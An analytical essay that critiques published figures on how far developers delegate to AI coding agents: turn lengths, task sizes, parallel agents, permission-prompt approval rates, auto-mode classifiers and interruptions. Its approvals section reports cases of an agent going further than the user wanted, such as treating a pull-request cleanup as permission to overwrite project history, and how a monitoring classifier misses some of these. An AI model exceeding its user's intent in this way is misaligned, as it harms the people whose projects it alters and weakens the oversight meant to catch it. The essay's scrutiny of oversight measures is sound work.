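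Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% between October and April. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate is coarse, but values rose within most kinds of work, so a shift toward higher-value kinds of work doesn't fully explain the increase. People were apparently delegating more valuable jobs, but not necessarily a larger share of the decisions in each job.

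### The autonomy rating

The Economic Index's autonomy rating, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), is another measure of who decides. A model rates each conversation as a whole, without listing the decisions in it. This avoids having to define a single decision, but readers can't tell which choices produced the rating.

Unlike the decision shares, the rating has had a small human check. Anthropic compared the model's answers on a few chat transcripts with a human researcher's, and checked the API version on internal and made-up data. It tested only whether the ratings were directionally correct. A short chat is also much easier to rate than a long coding session.

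In November 2025 the average autonomy score on Claude.ai was 3.4. Software development scored 3.5, as did help with personal life and everyday tasks, so a high score does not mean that the work is technical or high-stakes. Anthropic also found that chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API users, although the API traffic was far more automated.

In June 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork on this scale. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output, and by 0.37 points on average. For scripts and code snippets, the gap was 0.53 points. Tasks with one clear answer, such as calculations and translations, had the lowest ratings, and apps, games and presentations had some of the highest.

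A gap of 0.37 is about 9% of the scale's range, so the difference is moderate at most. The steps may also be unequal, so going from 2 to 3 may not increase delegation as much as going from 4 to 5.

Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating the same tasks more fully on Claude Code, and the other third to people using Claude Code more for types of output that leave many choices open. But tasks counted as the same may differ in size. A script from a chat may be ten lines long, while one from Claude Code may have to fit into a project with hundreds of files. Some of the apparent difference in delegation could therefore come from the size of the job.

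Model choice does not explain the whole gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, was used in 54% of the Claude Code sessions but 10% of the chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic looked only at conversations with Sonnet, another of its lines, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. But people choose the product to suit the job, so some of the remaining gap may reflect what they had already decided to delegate.

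## How long agents run, how large the tasks are and how many run at once

AI companies publish many figures on how long agents work. These are easier to collect than data on who made a decision, which require a person or a model to read the transcript. Anthropic's February 2026 study timed single turns in Claude Code. OpenAI's study of its Codex agent added up the time that all of a user's agents worked in a day and estimated how large the requested tasks were. These figures only partly support the conclusion readers often draw from them, that people are withdrawing from the work.

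### Turn length in Claude Code

The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. In the months before the study, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The longest turns changed much more. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer who starts 50 turns a day, with the same spread of lengths as everyone else, would have a turn that long about once every 20 working days, but a small group of users probably accounts for most of these long turns. A small repair like the O'Brien bug probably took about as long in January as in October.

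From mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks, and also notes that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. The new users alone could have caused the fall. Suppose existing users produce a million turns, 1,000 of them longer than 45 minutes, and new users add another million, all short. The 99.9th percentile now marks the cutoff for the longest 2,000 turns instead of the longest 1,000, so it drops below 45 minutes even though existing users haven't changed how they work.

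The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the end of Anthropic's chart as a slight decline from mid-January, while the newsletter Latent Space describes it as a dip followed by a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks of data on extreme turns can't establish a trend.

The median could have stayed stable even if people delegated more work over time, because faster models can offset bigger tasks. Anthropic offers a Fast Mode in which Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast. Suppose a turn consists of 30 minutes of the model writing and 10 minutes of tests running. In Fast Mode, the writing takes 12 minutes and the whole turn takes 22. If the developer then also asks the agent to repair the customer export and the invoices, the turn may take 40 minutes again but include much more work.

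Jellyfish Research has newer data on turn length, up to late April 2026. In its Claude Code telemetry, the median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. The median is consistent with Anthropic's because Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one. Jellyfish Research's parent company benefits commercially if managers believe that agents need measuring.

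The longest turns may not have doubled again after January, even though Jellyfish's figure is 94 minutes. Jellyfish's data come from companies, whereas Anthropic's covered all interactive use of Claude Code. Jellyfish also hasn't separated scripted runs from interactive ones, so its longest turns may include unattended jobs.

### Whether the models could handle more

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. One of its arguments is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly over time. If better models had caused the increase, the length should have jumped at each release.

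This is a reasonable argument, since users who gradually give the same model longer jobs must have been giving it less than it could do. But Anthropic's curve is a seven-day average, and users may take weeks to try a new model on bigger jobs, so better models could also produce a smooth rise. Jellyfish's breakdown by model is less smooth. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish interprets this as a new model extending how long agents run, but 90 minutes is within the older model's range, and the early peak may have occurred because the first people to try a new model have the largest jobs.

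Anthropic's second piece of evidence for unused capacity comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks were hardest and which had succeeded. Even if those judgements are right, a more capable model would succeed more often and need less help whether or not users had underused its predecessor. The figures are therefore weak evidence of unused capacity, though they are good evidence that the agents became more useful.

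METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and the other is the time the agent ran. If an agent worked ten times as fast as a person, it would do seven hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, which is more than METR's estimate. Developers who have to clean up after failures may also have good reason not to delegate tasks that the agent would fail half the time.

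METR's estimates have risen a lot since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Those hours measure how long the tasks take people, so they aren't comparable to a turn of 45 or 94 minutes, which is the agent's running time. Jellyfish confuses the two measures when it extrapolates METR's trend to agents that can run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

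A fairer test would compare the size of the tasks people delegate with that of the tasks agents can finish alone, measuring both by how long they would take a person. OpenAI has published some data on each.

### Larger requests, or more of them

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a small model, gpt-5-mini, to read Codex requests and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each would take an experienced person without AI. The estimates exclude waiting, approvals and the agent's running time. The sample was 0.1% of the users on personal plans who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

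The share of these users who made at least one request equivalent to more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request equivalent to more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

These are shares of users, not of requests, so they can rise just because people use Codex more. In an invented example, if a constant 0.5% of all requests are worth more than eight hours, about 2.5% of users who make 5 requests in a month will make at least one that large, compared with about 22% of users who make 50. (The formula is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where *n* is the number of requests.) Heavier use alone would then raise the share about ninefold, with no change in the size of a typical request.

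By the same formula, if the mix of requests had not changed, the rise from 2.1% to 25.6% would require each user to make roughly 14 times as many requests, while the rise from 35.4% to 70.2% would require only about 2.8 times as many. Because users differ, this gap does not prove that requests became larger. If about 30% of users never asked for more than an hour's work, a fifteenfold increase in requests would roughly fit both rises. Such an increase in five months seems unlikely, so larger requests probably account for part of the change. The monthly share of *requests* above eight hours would be much better evidence.

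The eight-hour threshold is also uncertain. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. This suggests that the model generally gives longer estimates for bigger tasks. But the correlations would be the same if every estimate were doubled, which would put a five-hour task at ten hours, over the threshold. Contest problems also take much less than a working day, so they can't show how accurate the estimates are around eight hours. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), advises readers to treat the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

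Users may still supervise an agent closely after giving it a large task. In May 2026, the first turn of a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. Johnston and colleagues infer that users tend to request the broadest work first and narrower refinements later. A developer might ask for a complete rewrite of an export system, then spend the afternoon correcting it in small steps. OpenAI's measure would count the rewrite regardless of the corrections that followed.

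According to Cursor, AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January, and the median pull request has more than doubled in size. Both increases could come from developers giving agents larger tasks, or from developers using agents more and agents writing more code for the same task.

### How often large tasks succeed without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports how agents perform for people in the company's research organisation. It grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them and used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

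The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures for tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

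OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Such a change could matter because success rates vary widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. If a hypothetical organisation delegated only these two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10% of the total to 40%, its overall success rate would rise from about 30% to about 47% without any improvement in the agents. The September report did find a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs. Agents have almost certainly improved since March as well, but the published figures don't show how much each change contributed to the rise.

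These results are evidence against a large overhang at OpenAI itself. Its researchers face no limits on how much AI they use, know the models well and already delegate tasks that would take a person most of a day. In October, nearly two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks failed or needed a person to step in. Without those interventions, some of the tasks that succeeded would probably have failed. There may still be an overhang among newer or more cautious users elsewhere, who may never have tried a task of that size.

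"Without human intervention" means only that no one intervened while the agent was working. A researcher may have spent an hour writing the instructions beforehand or checked every line of the result afterwards.

### Adding up a day of agent time

The Codex study measures running time per person per day. Johnston and colleagues add up the time each of a user's agents was active, leaving out scripted runs and people who didn't use Codex that day. Gaps count as active time unless they last more than 30 minutes, because longer gaps often mean the agent was paused or waiting for the user.

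Under this rule, a longer wait for the developer can result in a shorter runtime. Suppose an agent works on the O'Brien bug for five minutes in total but stops halfway to wait for the developer. The runtime is 25 minutes if the developer answers after 20 minutes, but only five minutes if the developer answers after an hour.

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent time. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since 7 April. These totals include time from agents running in parallel, so 71 hours is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock or seven running for ten hours. Daily runtime was much lower outside OpenAI. There, the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% for users in organisations and about 50% for individuals, while the typical user still ran agents only occasionally.

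By September, OpenAI was reporting that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. This figure adds up running time, so it is closer to a measure of input than of output. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours adds a full agent-workday even if it finds nothing to report. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nonetheless described the figure as more than three days of research output for every human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, is more careful and notes that the number can easily sound like extra researchers.

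### Several agents at once

The number of agents a person runs at once is better evidence about supervision than how long each agent runs, because a person with five agents at work can't watch all of them. Johnston and colleagues counted two agents as concurrent if their turns, in separate threads, overlapped for at least 30 seconds. They then took each user's highest number of concurrent agents during the week before 11 June 2026.

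By this measure, 67.4% of users in organisations and 63.9% of individual users never ran two agents at once. Most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI employees, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point in the week.

Since the measure is a weekly peak, a single half-minute overlap is enough to count. A developer who once asked a quick question in a second thread while tests ran in the first would be in the same group as someone who ran two agents all week. Slower turns also overlap more often, even if the developer starts the same number of them. The share of external users who routinely work in parallel must therefore be lower than the roughly one third who did so at least once.

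OpenAI's September report also found that more researchers were running four or more agents at a time. Its figures include subagents, which agents start themselves, so they aren't comparable with the June counts. The difference matters for supervision because someone counted as running four agents may have made only one request, to an agent that then started three subagents.

Cursor finds a similar divide among its users. In its most engaged group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Subagents had the widest adoption gap of the features Cursor compared. On 29 June 2026, 81% of the most engaged group used them, compared with 15% of the 50th-to-90th-percentile group.

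Cursor asks whether other developers will come to work as its heaviest users do now. Part of the gap between them and other users comes from how Cursor forms the groups. For the subagent comparison, it ranked people by how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they used in its agent panel. Running several agents uses many tokens, so people who do it tend to land in the top group for that reason alone. OpenAI's employees are also unusual, because they have unlimited use and training from colleagues. Both groups show that developers can work this way, but not that most will.

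### What a long run says about supervision

Jellyfish tries to measure supervision directly, as the percentage of a turn during which the human is actively involved. It calls 30% or less "low supervision". Among turns below the 90th percentile in length, 9% had low supervision, compared with 83% of turns above the 99.9th percentile.

Much of this difference comes from how the measure is calculated. One active minute is 50% of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn, in which a developer would have to be active for more than 28 minutes to score above 30%. Reading the agent's output without typing presumably doesn't count as activity. It is also unclear what counts as human activity within a turn, because Jellyfish defines a turn as ending just before the user's next active minute.

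Many of the long runs contain little to supervise. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output. Work on user interfaces and data pipelines also ran long mainly because of waiting.

When a long run does produce code, there can be so much that it is difficult to check. Jellyfish reports that long turns with low supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour, a speed chosen only for illustration, would need about 24 hours to read them. Some of those lines are probably in generated files that nobody needs to read. Still, a developer who plans to skip the individual steps and review everything at the end may find there is too much to review.

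The length of a turn mainly shows how long the agent could work without new instructions, and so how far a mistake could spread before the developer had to respond. If the agent decides in the first minute to strip apostrophes from names, a 45-second turn gives the developer an early chance to object, while a 90-minute turn may carry the decision into the invoices, address labels and customer database. Turn length doesn't reliably show how closely developers supervise the agent, because one may watch a long run and interrupt it after two minutes, while another may reply "continue" to every short turn without ever looking at the code.

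## Approval settings and permission prompts

Approvals are a more direct sign of supervision than running time, because a person has to act to give one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and that many have changed their settings to see fewer. These figures don't establish how carefully people read the remaining prompts, but an experiment described in the same post gives some idea.

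### How an action runs without a click

By default, Claude Code used to ask before each edit and each shell command (a text instruction to the operating system, such as one that runs the tests or deletes a folder). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions never produced a prompt, including reading files and searching the code, which can't change anything. Users could avoid the prompts for other actions in several ways.

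| Setting | What the user does | What then runs without a click | Remaining check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-rule | Writes a rule in a settings file | Actions that match the rule | Prompts for other actions |
| "Don't ask again" | Picks this option on a prompt | Later commands of the same kind | Prompts for other actions |
| Bypass mode | Starts Claude Code with prompts off | Everything | None |
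| Auto mode | Selects it, or keeps the default on some plans | Whatever the automated check lets through | A model that can block actions |

Allow-rules vary a lot in how much they permit. For the O'Brien bug, a rule that allows only the shop's test command would save a click each time the agent reran the tests. A rule that allows any Python program would also let the agent run a program it had just written to delete the order database. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

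Auto mode checks only some of an agent's actions. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the agent could read, search, edit files inside the project folder and do anything covered by a narrow allow-rule without waiting for a check. The user can review the edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, went to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations couldn't influence its decision. It first made a quick yes-or-no judgement that leaned towards blocking, then reasoned at more length only about the actions it had flagged.

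When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Auto mode also ignores very broad allow-rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. In the O'Brien fix, the classifier would check the test command but not the edits to the export code. It should block a command to delete the order database, because the developer never asked for the deletion.

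### Who turns the prompts off

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approval, about 20% of the time. The share rose gradually with experience and exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic sees this as a sign of growing trust, but it also notes that everyone started with the prompts on, so some users may have preferred auto-approve from the beginning and taken a while to turn it on.

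The most experienced users in these data are also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who auto-approve everything may be more likely to get that far because they don't have to wait for prompts. If auto-approvers were 2.7 times as likely as others to reach 750 sessions, the auto-approve share would rise from 20% to 40% even if nobody changed their setting. Some users surely did change theirs, but we can't tell how many from the two percentages. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so they hadn't simply stopped watching.

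Anthropic's August post has newer figures, from June 2026, for all active users of the command-line version. Of these, 49.5% had written an allow-rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have broad rules for languages such as Python. The wording suggests that these are percentages of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a Bash rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of only those who wrote rules, about half did.

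The post also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. This includes people who clicked it once and approved almost everything else by hand, so it is a poor guide to how most sessions run. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better guide, although it gives more weight to heavy users because it counts sessions rather than users. It can't be compared with the February figures to show a trend, because those covered only recent sign-ups and counted full auto-approve, which may include more than bypass mode.

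Employers sometimes choose the approval setting for their developers. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), company administrators can prevent Copilot's command-line tool and the VS Code editor from skipping permission prompts. Employers can also loosen approvals, as Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. In usage data, that decision could look like hundreds of people choosing to give up approvals.

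### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts by reflex.

Users may be approving permission prompts without reading them, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. Suppose Claude Code shows 1,000 prompts, and 30 of them ask for something the user should refuse. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, which is 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the 30 bad requests. We can't tell these reviewers apart without knowing which requests were bad.

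Cursor's automated check also approves nearly everything it reviews. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a classifier that reviews actions not already covered by an allowlist or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a command can affect). It blocks around 4% of these actions and approves about 96%, close to the approval rate for people using Claude Code. The two products send different actions for review, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the classifier's rate can't be explained by lapses in attention, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention.

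The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, from seven in 100 prompts to three, perhaps because users became less careful or because better models made fewer bad requests. The people answering the prompts had probably changed too, because auto mode launched in March and those who switched to it stopped seeing most prompts. Anthropic doesn't give a sample or a period for either figure, so there is no way to separate these explanations.

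However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more than individual actions. This is plausible and fits the finding that users make most of the planning decisions in a session and few of the execution decisions. But a plan is also more likely than a command to contain something a reasonable person would object to. A developer may reject a plan to strip the apostrophe from O'Brien, then approve every command in the repair that follows because all of them are fine. Developers also often use plan mode because they expect to discuss the plan, and some rejections are probably just requests for changes. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that many users take an active part in planning, but weaker evidence that they ought to refuse more than 3% of permission prompts.

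### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew that one of the requests was bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

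The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to reconstruct all four outcomes:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check (right-hand column). Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. Requiring both to approve every action would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

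The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits Gomes and McPeak's claim that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but fatigue may not be the only cause. Unless Anthropic randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

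Developers probably catch more dangerous commands in their own projects than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that the vendor wouldn't let them break anything important. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

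The study also comes from Anthropic, which was about to make auto mode the default and so had an interest in the result. The company decided which commands counted as dangerous, and obviously dangerous ones may be especially easy for a classifier to catch. The experiment doesn't measure how often either side would refuse a safe command, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's March post reports a test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, in which the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so indiscriminate blocking doesn't explain its high score.

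In the same post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 cases were in the sample only because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch such actions in real work. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand, but the experiment suggests that few people do this for long.

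Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users choose the mode to suit the work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checking each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but switches back when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be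 typical. But if many users behave like them, manual sessions contain more of the work where mistakes do serious harm, and would look worse even if the two forms of approval were equally good.

These two engineers also show how approvals can become more useful as they become rarer. An engineer is more likely to read each of three prompts about a production database than the sixtieth prompt in an afternoon of work on the order export.

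### The default changes

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default might get a one-time offer to switch, and nothing changed for those whose default was pinned. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the extra tokens auto mode's classifier uses. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

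In August, Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in for customers using its Enterprise plan, its API or cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock, and said it planned to change the default for them within about a month. In October, it promised to email enterprise administrators before any change, and in late November its page still described auto mode as opt-in for these customers. Administrators can already make auto mode the default for their organisation or turn it off.

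The new default makes figures from before and after August hard to compare. Suppose that 25 of 100 developers use bypass mode, 15 insist on approving actions themselves, and 60 keep the default settings. The share running without manual approval is then 25% if prompts are the default and 85% if auto mode is, even though nobody trusts the agent more. Anthropic had already noted in February that the old default pushed new users towards approving each action. The new default pushes them away from it, so a curve like the one that rose from 20% to 40% with experience might now start high and stay flat, or even fall as some users discover manual approval.

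The approval rate has the same problem because, after August, most of the remaining prompts on the affected plans go to people who chose to keep them. These people are probably more careful than average. If the approval rate fell from 97% to 90% in the next report, the most likely explanation would be that the less careful users had stopped seeing prompts.

The new default also affects measures of how long the agent works alone. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Part of such an increase is automatic, because a session that no longer stops for approval runs longer without a pause even if the task is the same.

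The number of human approvals and the total amount of checking can also move in opposite directions. When a developer switches from prompts to auto mode, a classifier replaces the person who approved the agent's actions. Switching from bypass mode to auto mode increases checking, because the classifier checks actions that previously went unchecked. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. A figure for the share of sessions in auto mode would combine both kinds of switch.

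Cursor has made a similar change by making Auto-review, which uses the classifier that Gomes and McPeak describe, the default mode for new users. The mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures can't show the size of the improvement, because one counts chats and the other counts actions, but new Cursor users now see few approval requests without having chosen that setting.

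### Cursor's acceptance step

Cursor also asks users to accept the agent's edits, but later than Claude Code's permission prompts do. According to a support reply in the forum thread *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, the agent writes its edits straight into the files, and the user then accepts or rejects them. Accepting an edit in Cursor is therefore more like reviewing a diff than answering a permission prompt. A separate setting controls approval for commands.

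According to Cursor's *Developer Habits Report* for spring 2026, the share of agent changes that reached a commit without this separate acceptance step rose from 7% in January 2026 to about 36% in May, with a jump in February. Cursor's Insights page still summarises the report but has no later figures for this series.

Cursor changed the acceptance step during the jump. Its editor had a setting, "Auto-Accept on Commit", that marked pending edits as accepted when the developer committed them. Cursor's 17 February release notes, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, list the removal of this setting, so committing now always accepts pending edits. A support reply in the forum thread *"Auto Accept on commit" setting removed / cannot be disabled* confirms that the removal was intentional. The same release also made diffs appear only in a separate review panel by default.

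The removal affected only people who had switched the setting off. They may have been a minority, since a user complained in *Cursor › Composer* that auto-accept was on by default in a version from July 2025. For people who left it on, a repair to the feature a few days earlier may have mattered more. In *Auto-Accept on Commit is broken*, about a December 2025 version, support called the failure a known issue. In *Auto-Accept on Commit does not Work*, a user reported in early February that they had to accept edits by hand even with the setting on, and later that it seemed to work again in a version dated 12 February. If Cursor counted these manual accepts as separate acceptances, the fault kept the January share artificially low and the repair raised it.

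Cursor briefly accepted some edits before users could see them. Users in *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes* (2026) complained that the February release had removed the review step that was their main reason for using Cursor, and several went back to an older version. Support confirmed a bug and later announced a fix. The bug may have added to the jump in February, but it probably doesn't explain why the share was still about 36% in May. Part of the May share could come from the permanent change to what happens at commit, and part from developers who really had stopped reviewing edits one by one.

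Developers may read every changed line of code without ever clicking to accept it. The user who reported the fault in early February preferred to read changes in git, the version-control program, and to treat the commit as acceptance. Cursor's support staff also advised users who had lost the old setting to check the diff in git before committing.

### From changes to developers

In *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely draws a much stronger claim from the Cursor series. The heading refers to AI *changes* accepted without manual review, but the text below it says that the share of *developers* who "no longer personally check the code" rose from 10% to "around 40%" in one month. Gergely connects the rise with the release of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

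The jump in Cursor's series came in February, too early for Opus 4.7 to explain it. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* still listed Opus 4.6 among the newer models it ran on. Better models may have helped keep the share high in later months.

The newsletter also describes a share of changes as a share of developers. The two can be very different because a few people produce so much of the code. According to the newsletter, the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week, and a user at the 90th percentile generates nearly 9,000. If 90 of 100 developers generate 700 lines each and the other 10 generate 9,000 each, the total is 153,000 lines. If six of the heavy users always skip the acceptance step and everyone else always uses it, 54,000 lines go through without that step. That is about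 35% of the total, which is close to Cursor's figure for May.

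## Interruptions, questions and corrections

A developer who has turned off permission prompts can still stop the agent, answer its questions, or tell it afterwards what it got wrong. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that experienced users stop Claude Code more often than newcomers, and took this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent. Data from outside the company suggest that interruptions are only a small part of users' corrections.

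### Why people interrupt

Users with around ten Claude Code sessions interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. These figures, like the study's auto-approve figures, cover only users who had signed up recently.

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions in context and group them by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. In 5%, the requirements had changed. The remaining third or so had other reasons.

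Only some of these interruptions are supervision. A developer who stops Claude because it is about to strip the apostrophe from the name O'Brien is checking the work, but one who stops it because the test suite has frozen may not have looked at the code. Stopping an agent for doing too much could be either. If Claude starts rewriting the whole export module to fix one line, the developer may object to the wait, the rewrite or both.

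### Whether experienced users monitor more closely

Anthropic attributes the rise from 5% to 9% to a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic describes as "some form of active monitoring". An interruption is good evidence that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but the rise could have other explanations.

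Experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, and its data show that people interrupt more when tasks are complex. Cursor also has evidence that developers take on harder work over time. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* summarises Cursor's research with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago on 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. High-complexity messages grew by 68% and low-complexity ones by 22%. Developers first used better models for more of the same work, and moved to more complex tasks only after four to six weeks.

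But harder tasks would have to become much more common to explain the whole rise. Suppose users of every experience level interrupted 4% of simple turns and 12% of complex ones. Complex turns would have to grow from one eighth of all turns to five eighths for the average to rise from 5% to 9%.

Another possibility is that experienced users see fewer approval prompts. Someone who approves actions by hand can reject a bad command when the prompt appears, whereas someone on auto-approve has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users object no more often. But as users gained experience, full auto-approve rose only from about 20% to just over 40% of sessions. If the approval setting alone determined how often people interrupted, users on full auto-approve would have to interrupt about 21% of turns and everyone else about 1% to produce the observed rates. A gap that large seems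 unlikely, though allow-rules also remove prompts for people who haven't switched to full auto-approve.

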